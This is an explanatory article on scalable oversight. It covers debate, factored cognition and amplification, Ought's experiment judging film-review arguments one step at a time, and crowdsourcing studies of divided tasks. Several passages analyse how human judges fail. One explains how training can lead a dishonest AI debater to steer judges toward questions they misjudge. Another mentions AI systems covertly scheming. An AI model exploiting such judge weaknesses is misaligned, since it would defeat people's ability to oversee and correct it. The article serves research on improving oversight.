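# How Reliable Human Judgment Is in the Unfamiliar Tasks of AI Oversight

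## What oversight schemes ask people to judge

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people correctly supervise AI systems on work they could not check unaided. Most of its proposals break down a question that is too hard for a person until a small question remains, then ask a person to answer it. That person is called the judge, though in some experiments a weaker AI model takes the role. The scheme depends on the judge answering correctly, but the small questions are often unusual. They may concern one inference from a proof in a field the judge has never studied, or a single dot from a photograph. People have little practice with such questions, so their record on ordinary ones is an uncertain guide.

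### Why training depends on human verdicts

A developer who trains an AI system needs a way to score its behavior. Sometimes a program can do this, as in Go, where the rules determine who won. Most useful tasks have no such program, so people have to demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a further class of tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks or take in enough information to judge how well they were done. Results such as economic growth over several years may eventually show this, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive.

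In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people compare a system's outputs and training pushes the system toward the kind they prefer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) lists other methods that draw on human judgment less visibly, including constitutional AI, where a model assesses outputs against written principles, and filtering the text that models first learn from.

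Oversight becomes harder when the judge knows less than the system. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, write that people's direct answers can be wrong because people have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions need more computation than a person can do in their head. An advanced system may then produce plausible answers with errors that nobody notices. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system that learns from human ratings may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people rate best.

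*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns plans to hand safety research to AI agents, states that on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness". That would be too strong as a claim about judgment in general, because approval usually carries some information, though less than a developer would like. When Shi and colleagues gave 3,957 safety-relevant items to online raters, unassisted committees of three reached the reference answer on 62.5% of them. This figure describes hard cases, because the researchers had chosen datasets on which AI models also make many mistakes.

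### Three ways to reduce a hard question

Debate, factored cognition and amplification emerged around 2018. All three treat a hard question as the root of a tree, which branches into the considerations that bear on the answer, and then into the considerations that bear on those. A person directly answers the questions at the ends of the branches, which are called leaf questions.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers by taking turns making short statements. A judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each debater for winning. The scheme relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example of choosing a holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive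 in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge never sees the full list of beaches, prices and flight times. Because the debaters have argued about only one consideration, the judge has to decide only whether the passport will arrive in time.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to explain why a judge can check one branch of a debate instead of the whole tree. Suppose a debater, Alice, says how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about twenty halvings, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With some addition and one test, the judge has checked a count that would otherwise take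 about a million tests. If Alice's original count was true, Bob has no winning reply.

The same reasoning gives a theorem that, with perfect play and a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who simply checks a proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. Unlike a human judge, the judge in the theorem is an algorithm that makes no mistakes.

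The leaves that a human judge would face can be strange. In one thought experiment from Irving and colleagues, two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long and narrow their disagreement to a short argument: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; therefore the free functor is unique. The judge, who has never heard of a functor, must say whether the last statement follows from the others. In another, a debate runs to 100 statements and the judge can follow only three at a time. Irving and colleagues expected such examples to make readers uneasy, and left it to experiments to determine whether people can judge them reliably.

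Factored cognition divides a problem among many people instead of staging a contest. Ought, a non-profit research group, developed a version for human workers. Each worker receives one question and a short time, perhaps fifteen minutes, to answer it, write notes or pass on subquestions. A different person takes each subquestion under the same rules. Workers see only the parts of long documents that they choose to open. The scheme deliberately keeps anyone from holding the whole problem in mind, because it aims to make every step of the thinking explicit enough for a machine to learn. People who answer the lowest-level subquestions see a narrow question without the reason for asking it. For instance, a worker might have to say which of two dates in a paragraph is earlier, without knowing that a judgment about a company's liability depends on the answer.

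Amplification replaces most of those workers with AI copies. A person receives a question, thinks of useful subquestions, sends them to several copies of the current model, and combines their replies into an answer. The model is then trained to produce that answer directly. At first its replies are useless, and the person can answer only easy questions alone. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. For material too large to read, such as a hundred-page design document, Christiano and colleagues suggest showing the person small parts as needed, until the questions depend only on isolated facts. They tested the training method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program instead of a person. They acknowledge that these experiments did not test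 whether people can divide up real tasks.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge reads 100 steps from various arguments, of which 20 are faulty and 80 are sound. The judge flags 25 steps as faulty, but only 15 of them are. The other 10 are false alarms, and the judge misses 5 faulty steps.

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 15 faults caught plus 70 sound steps passed, out of 100, or 85%. *Precision* is the share of flagged steps that are faulty, 15 out of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of faulty steps that the judge catches, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Accuracy alone can mislead, since a judge who flagged nothing would score 80% and catch no faults.

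*Calibration* is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, feeling 90% sure of 50 and 80% sure of the other 50. If 45 of the first group and 40 of the second turn out right, the judge is perfectly calibrated. If the judge had felt 99% sure of every verdict, accuracy would still be 85%, but the judge's confidence would be little help in deciding which verdicts to double-check.

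The five missed faults could reflect random or systematic error. Each judge may have a one-in-four chance of overlooking any given fault, through a lapse of attention or an unlucky guess, with different judges overlooking different faults. This is *random error*, and a majority vote reduces it. If the lapses are independent, three judges voting together catch about 84% of the faults and eleven catch about 97%. The five steps may instead all contain the same tempting fallacy, which nearly every judge falls for. This is *systematic error*. Eleven judges voting together then miss the same five steps that one judge missed, and their agreement makes the wrong verdict look reliable.

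### The questions people meet and the questions a scheme produces

All these figures hold only for the mix of questions used to measure them. If faults were rare, at ten in every 1,000 steps, an equally good judge would catch seven or eight of them and raise about 124 false alarms, so precision would fall from 60% to about 6%.

An oversight scheme changes both the share of steps that are faulty and which steps come up at all. The *natural distribution* is the mix of questions that people ordinarily meet. The *induced distribution* is the mix that a scheme gives its judges once training has shaped the AI systems in it. The two can be very different, so a low error rate on one is weak evidence of a low error rate on the other.

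Suppose judges are wrong on only 2% of ordinary questions, and call those questions the bad set. If a scheme draws half its questions from the bad set, at least half of the judges' verdicts will be wrong, even though the judges are no worse than before. The bad set now comes up 25 times as often as in ordinary life, 50% against 2%. In general, if judges err on a fraction ε of ordinary questions and a scheme asks the questions they get wrong *k* times as often, its error rate is at least *k*ε. The rate may be higher still, because the scheme can also produce odd questions that nobody ordinarily meets, and the 2% figure is no evidence about those.

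This can happen without anyone planning it, because training rewards a debater for winning and so strengthens whatever lines of argument lead to a favourable verdict. For a debater with a false answer, those lines end in the bad set. An honest opponent steers toward leaves that the judge gets right. Irving and colleagues saw some of this concentration in a toy debate about handwritten digits, with a program as judge. The program's mistakes on randomly chosen pixels were spread across many digits, while the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, although debate raised accuracy overall. Amplification has no opponent looking for weak spots, but its questions drift too. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover every subquestion that arises along the way, as well as the questions people care about.

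Researchers can sample the induced distribution by running the trained systems and recording what reaches the judge. Nobody has a comparable record of the cases people ordinarily judge. Estimating the error rate on either distribution requires correct answers from another source, and oversight schemes are meant for questions that lack one. Designers of protocols that tolerate a small share of wrong verdicts therefore have to say which distribution the share refers to.

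### Testing the schemes on people

The 2018 papers contained almost no evidence about human judges. In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed gathering some without waiting for better AI. Language models of the time could not hold a debate, so people would play every role. Two would argue, one of them for a false answer, and a third would judge. The idea came from research on human-computer interaction, where a person sometimes plays the part of a machine that does not exist yet.

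Irving and Askell wanted each experiment to test whether the winning strategy is an honest one for a given task and judge. Most people are inexperienced liars, so an honest debater's win over one is little evidence that honesty would beat an AI system that has practised against itself at length. They therefore wanted debaters to train and the weaker ones to drop out. They also wanted questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, plausible false answers, a few facts that the judge can check, and no way for a debater's voice or hesitation to reveal a lie.

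They suspected that debate would correct a judge's errors if the judge's ability were above some threshold, and amplify them if it were below. This was only an intuition, and they did not know whether most people are above or below that threshold. If ordinary judges proved too weak, they hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project who outdid many professionals.

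In an informal trial the researchers ran on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never cleared up the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout. AI systems can now act as the debaters, but UK AISI still asks for human trials, including trials in which people play the AI roles when a protocol is beyond current models.

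### Five weaknesses in human supervision

Writing from the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, and that researchers have hardly examined how good those judgments are. They name five bottlenecks: people's judgment is biased and shifts with context; their values differ and conflict; their attention is limited; they are limited in reasoning about hypothetical situations; and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise.

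These weaknesses do different kinds of damage. Bias produces systematic error. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues cite anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they saw earlier, and the way an irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases can lead to systematic errors when people check models more capable than themselves. Missing expertise usually produces systematic error too, since lay judges tend to lack the same knowledge. Leaf questions are meant to get around this weakness, because someone who cannot assess a proof may still be able to assess one inference from it.

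Lapses of attention are closer to random, so adding judges helps, but it also uses more of the attention that was scarce to begin with. UK AISI points to a harder version of this problem in auditing, where a person has to stay alert for the rare harmful action in a stream of AI actions that are nearly all harmless. Counterfactual reasoning is difficult in a different way, because when a judge has to say how a system should behave in an emergency that has never happened, there is no outcome to correct a bad answer.

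Conflicting values undermine measurements of accuracy, precision and recall, because all three require a right answer. UK AISI assumes in its agenda that one exists, at least in theory, for the outputs it considers. Irving and Askell give the example of one person handing money to another, where how much the recipient should return varies between communities. Two judges could disagree about the amount without either being wrong, and a majority vote would only show which community had more judges.

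## Judging one step of an argument without seeing the rest

A person who judges one step of an argument has to say whether a conclusion follows from its premises, without knowing where the premises came from or what the conclusion is for. If people could do this reliably, they could check an argument of any length, because nobody would have to read more than a small piece of it. William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought published the main experiment on this question, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. Their judges beat chance, but the margin depended heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts.

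### Claim trees about film reviews

Each trial began with a review by the film critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that they could call true or false with at least 90% confidence, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, by building a claim tree. The tree had the claim itself, called the root claim, at the top, several subclaims below it, and short quotes from the review below each subclaim.

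A second expert read the same Ebert review and added rebuttals, which also had to be quotes from it. A good rebuttal might show that a supporting quote meant something else in context. Because the second expert could only quote, they could not explain a rebuttal or describe a gap in the reasoning.

Each judge saw one step and its rebuttal quotes, but not the review or the rest of the tree. Some judges estimated how likely the root claim was if all its subclaims were true. Others estimated how likely one subclaim was given the quotes supporting it. All of them answered with a number from 0% to 100% and explained it in writing. The quotes supporting a subclaim totaled at most 200 characters, while a full review could be as long as 5,000.

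No judge in this scheme assesses the whole argument, so the researchers needed a rule for combining verdicts on steps into a verdict on the claim. They counted a claim as true only if the judges accepted every step in its tree.

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. The root claim was true in 24 of them and false in 25. The 49 trees contained 207 steps, about four per tree. The researchers also made two simpler versions of each argument, one with quotes attached directly to the root claim and one with no evidence. They collected 2,722 judgments across the three versions, 1,552 of them on the full trees.

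On the bare claims, judges did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to pick one answer, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. General knowledge about films evidently didn't help, so any success on the fuller versions came from the evidence.

With the full trees (depth 2, in Ought's terms), the scheme classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. The scheme classified only one of the 25 false claims as true, but it also classified 14 of the 24 true claims as false. The version with quotes attached directly to the root claim scored 65%, so the experiment offers little evidence that breaking an argument into more steps helped.

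### The settings behind the 69%

Judges disagreed widely about the same step. To get one number per step, Ought sorted the estimates from lowest to highest and took the value at a chosen *percentile*. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 1st is close to the lowest estimate. A step passed if this value was above a chosen *threshold*.

The same judgments can pass or fail a step depending on the percentile and threshold Ought uses. Suppose four judges give a step 20%, 65%, 80% and 90%. The 1st percentile of these is about 21%, the 25th is about 54% and the median is 72.5%. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, the step would fail, and so would the whole tree. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the step would pass. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it would fail.

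These are settings that Ought actually tried on the full trees. The counts in the lower three rows follow from the rates it published.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 55% |

A researcher who had chosen the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold in advance would have reported 59% accuracy, or 29 correct answers, only four more than calling every claim false would give. Ought chose the settings in the top row after seeing the data, picking the pair that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Choosing settings this way tends to make the result look better than it is. On the bare claims, where judges had nothing to base a judgment on, it produced settings with 55% accuracy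 and perfect precision by accepting just two claims, both true.

The strict setting plausibly did well because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% on most steps, even for false claims the experts had made up. Among people who lean toward yes, one person's strong doubt may be more informative than the group's average. But relying on the lowest estimate also lets a careless judge do the most damage. Each full tree received about 32 judgments, and a single very low one could be enough to reject the claim. Each extra judge adds another chance of a low estimate, so the outcome depends partly on how many people judge a step, which Ought did not hold constant.

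### How the judges went wrong

Ought used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold to study the errors. It listed nine false claims that passed, one more than its 59% figure implies, and twelve true claims that failed.

For eight of the nine false claims, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One root claim was that the reviewer, Ebert, was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, he emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. None of these subclaims shows that he was glad the *political statement* had spread, although together they sound like strong support. He was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because Ebert had written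 nothing about the weaknesses of an argument that someone else later made about his review.

A judge who checks an argument piece by piece has no list of what the argument should contain. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI judges that grade answers against a reference text. When the grade depended on how much of the reference an answer covered, splitting the answer into claims didn't show the judges what it had left out. Splitting the reference instead did, and produced the most accurate grades on one of the datasets. With human judges, the equivalent might be to list the evidence a claim needs before anyone looks at the evidence offered. Ought proposed the simpler remedy of letting rebuttals make their own claims instead of only quoting, but did not test it.

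Steps that were still too complicated also contributed to eight of the nine errors. The judge of the China claim had to notice the difference between a film and its political statement while weighing four subclaims and a rebuttal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the same difficulty about assessing evidence that an AI system is safe. One step might be to decide how relevant an experiment is to whether a new system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Experts may disagree about this even when it is the only question they have to answer. Dividing the assessment still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how far that is true of this kind of research.

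Other false claims passed because a quote was misleading on its own. One root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes from Ebert's review described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature adults, and one member of the group was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short rebuttal. Ought describes the problem using probabilities, where *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text. Someone who sees only the quote should think the claim more likely than not, P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6. Someone who has also read the review should nearly rule it out, P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1. A judge can therefore reason well and still be wrong, and adding judges would not correct this, since they would all see the same quote.

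Research on translation gives cleaner evidence about the loss of context, because experimenters can keep the text the same and change only how much of it people see. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked raters to compare human and machine translations of Chinese news. The raters preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw isolated sentences. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), raters who judged adequacy, or how well a translation conveys the original meaning, preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents but showed no significant preference when they saw single sentences in random order. In one article, the machine had given the same festival different names in two sentences. A rater who sees only one of those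 sentences has little reason to mark it down.

Some questions about a step are easier to answer in isolation than others. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a collection of AI reasoning checked by people, divided the checking into two tasks. Annotators saw a step without further context when deciding whether a source paragraph supported it. They saw the full chain when deciding whether the step was logically correct, because they had to consider whether the overall reasoning was missing something. This was a choice of method, and the paper did not measure how annotators would have done the second task without the full chain. Ought's judges, who had no chain to look at, did have trouble with that task.

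For six of the twelve true claims that failed, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. A reviewer might show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. One review conveyed its approval through a long account of the indignities a decent woman puts up with, such as a stranger spoiling the plot of her novel, and no single sentence in that account expresses much of an opinion about the film. The experts' mistakes in writing claims or choosing quotes contributed substantially to eight of the twelve failures, so the judges were not always to blame.

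### What Ought thought was wrong with its study

Ought published a long list of the experiment's flaws alongside the results. Each expert wrote both a claim and its tree, with instructions to pick claims that suited a tree of this size. The experts knew what the experiment was for. Their claims stayed close to the text, so the results may not extend to arguments that make larger inferences. People with no training in arguing for falsehoods may have done it badly, which would make the judges look better than they are.

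Ought had too few participants, so many of them judged several steps of the same tree and could have pieced together the context they were supposed to lack. Ought avoided this where possible, and asked people to report when it happened so that their judgments could be excluded. Some judges of the full trees saw more text than judges of the simpler version, which should have given the full trees an advantage. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. Judges disagreed widely, which Ought took as a sign that the task was unclear. It suggested that starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic, might be worthwhile.

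Some of these flaws would have raised the scores and others would have lowered them, so neither 69% nor 59% is a good estimate of how well people can judge isolated steps. The examples of errors are more useful because they show specific ways a step can look sound to someone who has not read the source.

### When the weakest step decides

Rejecting an argument because of one bad step makes sense if the conclusion depends on every step. But a judge who follows this rule and mistakenly rejects one step of a sound argument will reject the whole argument. Longer arguments have more steps where this can happen.

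Suppose judges accept a sound step 85% of the time and a flawed step 40% of the time, and their errors on different steps are independent. A true argument with four sound steps passes only if the judges accept every step, which happens 0.85⁴, or 52%, of the time. A false argument with one flawed step and three sound ones passes 0.40 × 0.85³, or 25%, of the time. These made-up rates give results close to Ought's at the 25th percentile, where half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones passed.

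With ten steps, the true argument passes 20% of the time and the false one 9%. Fewer false arguments get through than with four steps, but the scheme now rejects four out of five true ones. It is also no better at telling them apart, because at any length the true argument is 0.85 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.1, times as likely to pass as the false one. If half of all arguments were true, about 68% of those that passed would be true.

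Making judges more willing to accept sound steps solves only part of the problem. If they accepted 98% of sound steps and still accepted 40% of flawed ones, a sound ten-step argument would pass 82% of the time, but one with a single flawed step would still pass 33% of the time. Judges also have to catch flawed steps more often to separate true arguments from false ones better. A four-step argument with two flaws passes only 12% of the time at the original rates, so someone trying to get a false argument accepted would do best to rely on a single flaw.

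Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A confusing topic could lead judges to reject several sound steps in the same argument, but one rejection is already enough to fail it. If errors bunched together as much as possible, true arguments of any length would pass 85% of the time, and false ones with a single flaw would pass 40% of the time. Assuming independence therefore understates how often both kinds of argument pass.

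The rule is harder to defend when several separate pieces of evidence support a claim, because losing one may leave the claim nearly as likely as before. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that a safety assessment combines many probabilities whose uncertainties are often related. Ten research papers may appear to support a conclusion independently when they all share one doubtful assumption. Every step can then pass even though the conclusion is far less certain than it looks.

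People who instead read the whole argument and give an overall verdict seem to forgive individual faults. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of machine-written summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their source. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five AI models judged each sentence separately, and the researchers compared the human labels with the average of the sentence verdicts and with the lowest one. On two of the collections, the human labels followed the average more closely than the lowest verdict for all five models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five.

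The AI verdicts contained errors, which could produce this pattern by themselves because a single error affects the lowest verdict more than the average. Zhang and colleagues checked and found that every model's error rate was low enough for their conclusion to hold. They also reviewed summaries that people had called faithful although all five models had flagged a sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful. These results give some support to collecting a verdict on each step and applying the strict rule mechanically, provided that judges rarely reject sound steps.

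### Tests with people since 2020

No later experiment appears to have repeated Ought's design, in which each judge sees only one step and the weakest step decides the outcome. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test related skills, but their participants had more context.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students looked for mistakes in solutions to school mathematics problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, all of which the students could see. They identified the wrong step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph that showed how the steps connect. The graph revealed steps one at a time and let students go back, so they could focus on one step without losing the context. It also included colour coding and a summary of the problem, and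 the experiment cannot separate the effects of these features.

The students also judged whether each solution was correct, and were right 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with the graph. Both scores are below the 90% they would have scored by calling every solution wrong, since nine in ten contained an error. The paper also reports the same test statistic for three different measures, which is probably a mistake. The scores for finding the wrong step are more informative, because a student cannot find it just by assuming that every solution is wrong.

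A single sentence can be hard to check even with good resources. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people, who could search the web, rate the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If majority votes were right at that same rate on accurate sentences, and their errors were independent, an answer made up of ten accurate sentences would pass the weakest-step rule only 12% of the time.

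In other experiments, an AI model divides the question and people answer the parts it is unsure of. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search. It lowered accuracy by almost 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test covered only 122 questions from eight datasets.

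On three datasets about detecting deception, dividing the question made no difference. The question was whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously, but the model split up the content of each conversation, producing subtasks about gardening advice, for example. None of the subtasks was about suspicious behavior, so a person could answer them all correctly without contributing to the verdict. Ought's judges, by contrast, were shown the relevant claim, though they overlooked the missing evidence.

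Shi and colleagues tried a version in which the model explained how each subtask served the overall goal. With this help, committees of three raters were right 64.5% of the time, two percentage points more often than without it. But on questions that the AI model got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The model had often filled in the answers already, and in one dataset it supplied 96% of them, so raters there were mostly reviewing its work. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the differences, but a fall in accuracy on the AI's own mistakes is still worrying in a method for overseeing AI.

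It is also hard to tell which steps belong in the tree. AI models often write out their reasoning before answering, but a sentence in that reasoning may not support the later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences the model relied on. They removed earlier sentences one at a time and recorded whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. They asked 80 people to pick, from four candidates, the sentence whose removal had made a difference. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

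This is a different skill from judging whether an argument is valid. In one example, the sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, which gives no logical support. A judge could correctly find every written step sound and still know little about how the model reached its answer.

Ought had hoped to use deeper trees to check claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) announced the first results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a reader there, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that no further experiments seemed to have followed. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's guide to its later approach, applies the idea to language models, with the aim of dividing their reasoning into steps that people can supervise.

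## Dividing a task among people who each see a part

In Ought's film-review experiment, someone else had already divided the argument into steps, so the judges never had to decide what to ask. A scheme that divides up a whole task needs people or AI systems that can do the dividing, which is a different skill from answering the resulting questions. Research on crowdsourcing has tested both skills since about 2010, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where strangers do short tasks for small payments. In the systems that worked best, researchers planned the division in advance and the workers carried it out.

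### Find, fix and verify

In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. Based on dozens of earlier experiments, they expected poor work about 30% of the time on open-ended tasks. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who inserted a single character into a paragraph full of mistakes. Others did too much, such as one who replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row.

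To control both kinds of worker, Soylent splits the job into three stages. When a writer wants a paragraph shortened, ten workers first mark phrases that could be cut (Find). The program keeps any phrase that at least two of them marked. Five workers then see the paragraph with that phrase highlighted and rewrite only the phrase (Fix). Finally, five new workers flag rewrites that have bad grammar or change the meaning (Verify), and the program removes any rewrite that a majority flags. Separating Find from Fix stops lazy workers from correcting only the easiest mistake they can see.

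The shortened versions of five texts, ranging from a blog post to dense technical writing, were 78% to 90% of the original length. A typical edit took about two minutes of work across the three stages, plus 18.5 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average.

Verify was a weak filter for grammar. Of 126 rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of those (51%) along with 15 grammatical ones, so 56% of the rewrites they removed were ungrammatical. This lowered the ungrammatical share from 29% to 20%. The voters judged 74% of the rewrites correctly, compared with 71% if every rewrite had been passed. These figures may slightly understate their accuracy, because the voters also had to look for changes in meaning, and some of the 15 grammatical rewrites may have had them.

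Workers did better at proofreading. They found 33 of the 49 errors in the five test texts, and the corrections that won the final vote fixed 29, although 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues took this as a sign that workers are much better at checking than at writing. The type of vote may also have mattered, because proofreading voters picked the best of several corrections and needed to recognise only a single good one, whereas voters on shortened text had to spot every bad suggestion.

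Of the 20 errors that survived the proofreading, workers missed 16 in the Find stage, when they were deciding where to look. They missed the other four in later stages, when a more obvious mistake in the same passage drew their attention away.

Workers in the Fix stage could see the whole paragraph but not each other's edits. One technical sentence described two parts of a key, each followed by an explanation in parentheses. One worker cut an explanation, while another cut a phrase and kept its explanation. Each edit was reasonable alone, but together they left the sentence lopsided.

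### Small tasks compared with whole ones

Soylent combined small tasks with extra workers and voting, so its results don't show what small tasks achieve alone. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Break It Down* by having 110 people each do one type of task both whole and in pieces. Forty-two added up a ten-item receipt, both all at once and by adding one item at a time to a running total. Another 28 sorted seven lines by how many odd numbers each contained, both by dragging the lines into order and by comparing two at a time. The remaining 40 transcribed 30 seconds of an audiobook, both as one recording and as five clips.

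People made fewer errors on all three tasks when the work was split into pieces. For arithmetic, the statistical model estimates that about 10% of totals were wrong with the whole task and 5% with the pieces. When asked about difficulty, an average of 77% of participants preferred the pieces. But arithmetic and sorting took longer in pieces. Cheng and colleagues report a difference of about 42 seconds for the receipt task without interruptions, although their statistical model implies about 19. Transcription took about the same time either way, probably because people were already pausing the recording to work in parts.

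In half of the trials, eight arithmetic questions appeared at random moments and blocked the task until the participant answered correctly. The interruptions slowed people down on the whole receipt but had little effect on their time on the pieces. Across all three tasks, this difference between the formats was only a trend (p < 0.10). Interruptions had no measurable effect on errors in either format.

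These results are good evidence that people answer narrow questions carefully when someone has chosen the questions well. They are weaker evidence that work can be divided among strangers, because each participant did every piece alone. The tasks were also easy to divide, since it is obvious which lines of a receipt to add.

### When nobody sees the whole

Some tasks have parts that people cannot judge separately. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) asked workers to rate the importance of each scene in a 104-minute film and in a short detective story. In the story, two police officers disagree about whether a man was already dead when they left him in a burning apartment. One says his skin was warm, but that officer had just been handling snow. The other says it was cold, but she had been feeling her way along a hot wall. A worker who reads only the scene with the snow has no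 reason to think the snow matters.

Verroios and Bernstein dealt with this by building a tree of summaries from the scenes upward and then passing the summaries back down. Workers each read four scenes and wrote a summary. Others voted for the best summaries and combined three of them into a broader one, and this was repeated until a single summary covered the whole plot. On the way down, new workers read the summaries from the top to their own part of the tree, described the most important event in each branch below, and rated it from 1 to 7. The program then scaled each worker's ratings so that no scene could matter more than the branch it belonged to. If a branch had a score of 0.5 and a worker rated its three scenes 3, 3 and 6, the scenes received 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

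Four experienced freelancers who had seen or read the whole film or story provided the reference ranking. When listing fewer than nine of the film's most important scenes, workers using the tree were three to four times as precise as workers who saw only four consecutive scenes. For lists of more than four scenes, they did nearly as well as workers who had watched the whole film. The gains on the story were smaller, averaging about 50% for lists of up to eleven scenes.

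Adding ratings did not improve the results from workers who saw only isolated film scenes. Their errors were evidently systematic, since they all lacked the same information. Giving workers the top-level summary helped, and for the story it helped almost as much as the full tree. It helped less for the film, because a short summary left out too much of the plot.

The tree was expensive. Running it cost $210 for the film and $70 for the story, whereas paying workers to take in everything cost $80 and $40. Verroios and Bernstein also give a formula for the working time. If *n* scenes last *T* minutes each and *r* workers rate each scene, a single pass takes *Trn* minutes of work. A tree that combines *b* items at a time takes

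2*Trn* + 3*Tr*(*n* − 1)/(*b* − 1),

which is about three times as much when *b* is close to 4. Showing every worker the whole film also requires only *Trn*. By this estimate the tree never saves labour, so its advantage is that it can handle material too long for any one person, and finish sooner because many people work at once.

The downward pass can also repair mistakes. In another test, workers solved a 462,400-piece puzzle in which word patterns formed letters and numbers, and patterns of those letters and numbers formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward pass, the racket and much of the player's torso were missing. Workers who had seen the rough picture then re-rated the pieces below it, and the racket and torso became much clearer.

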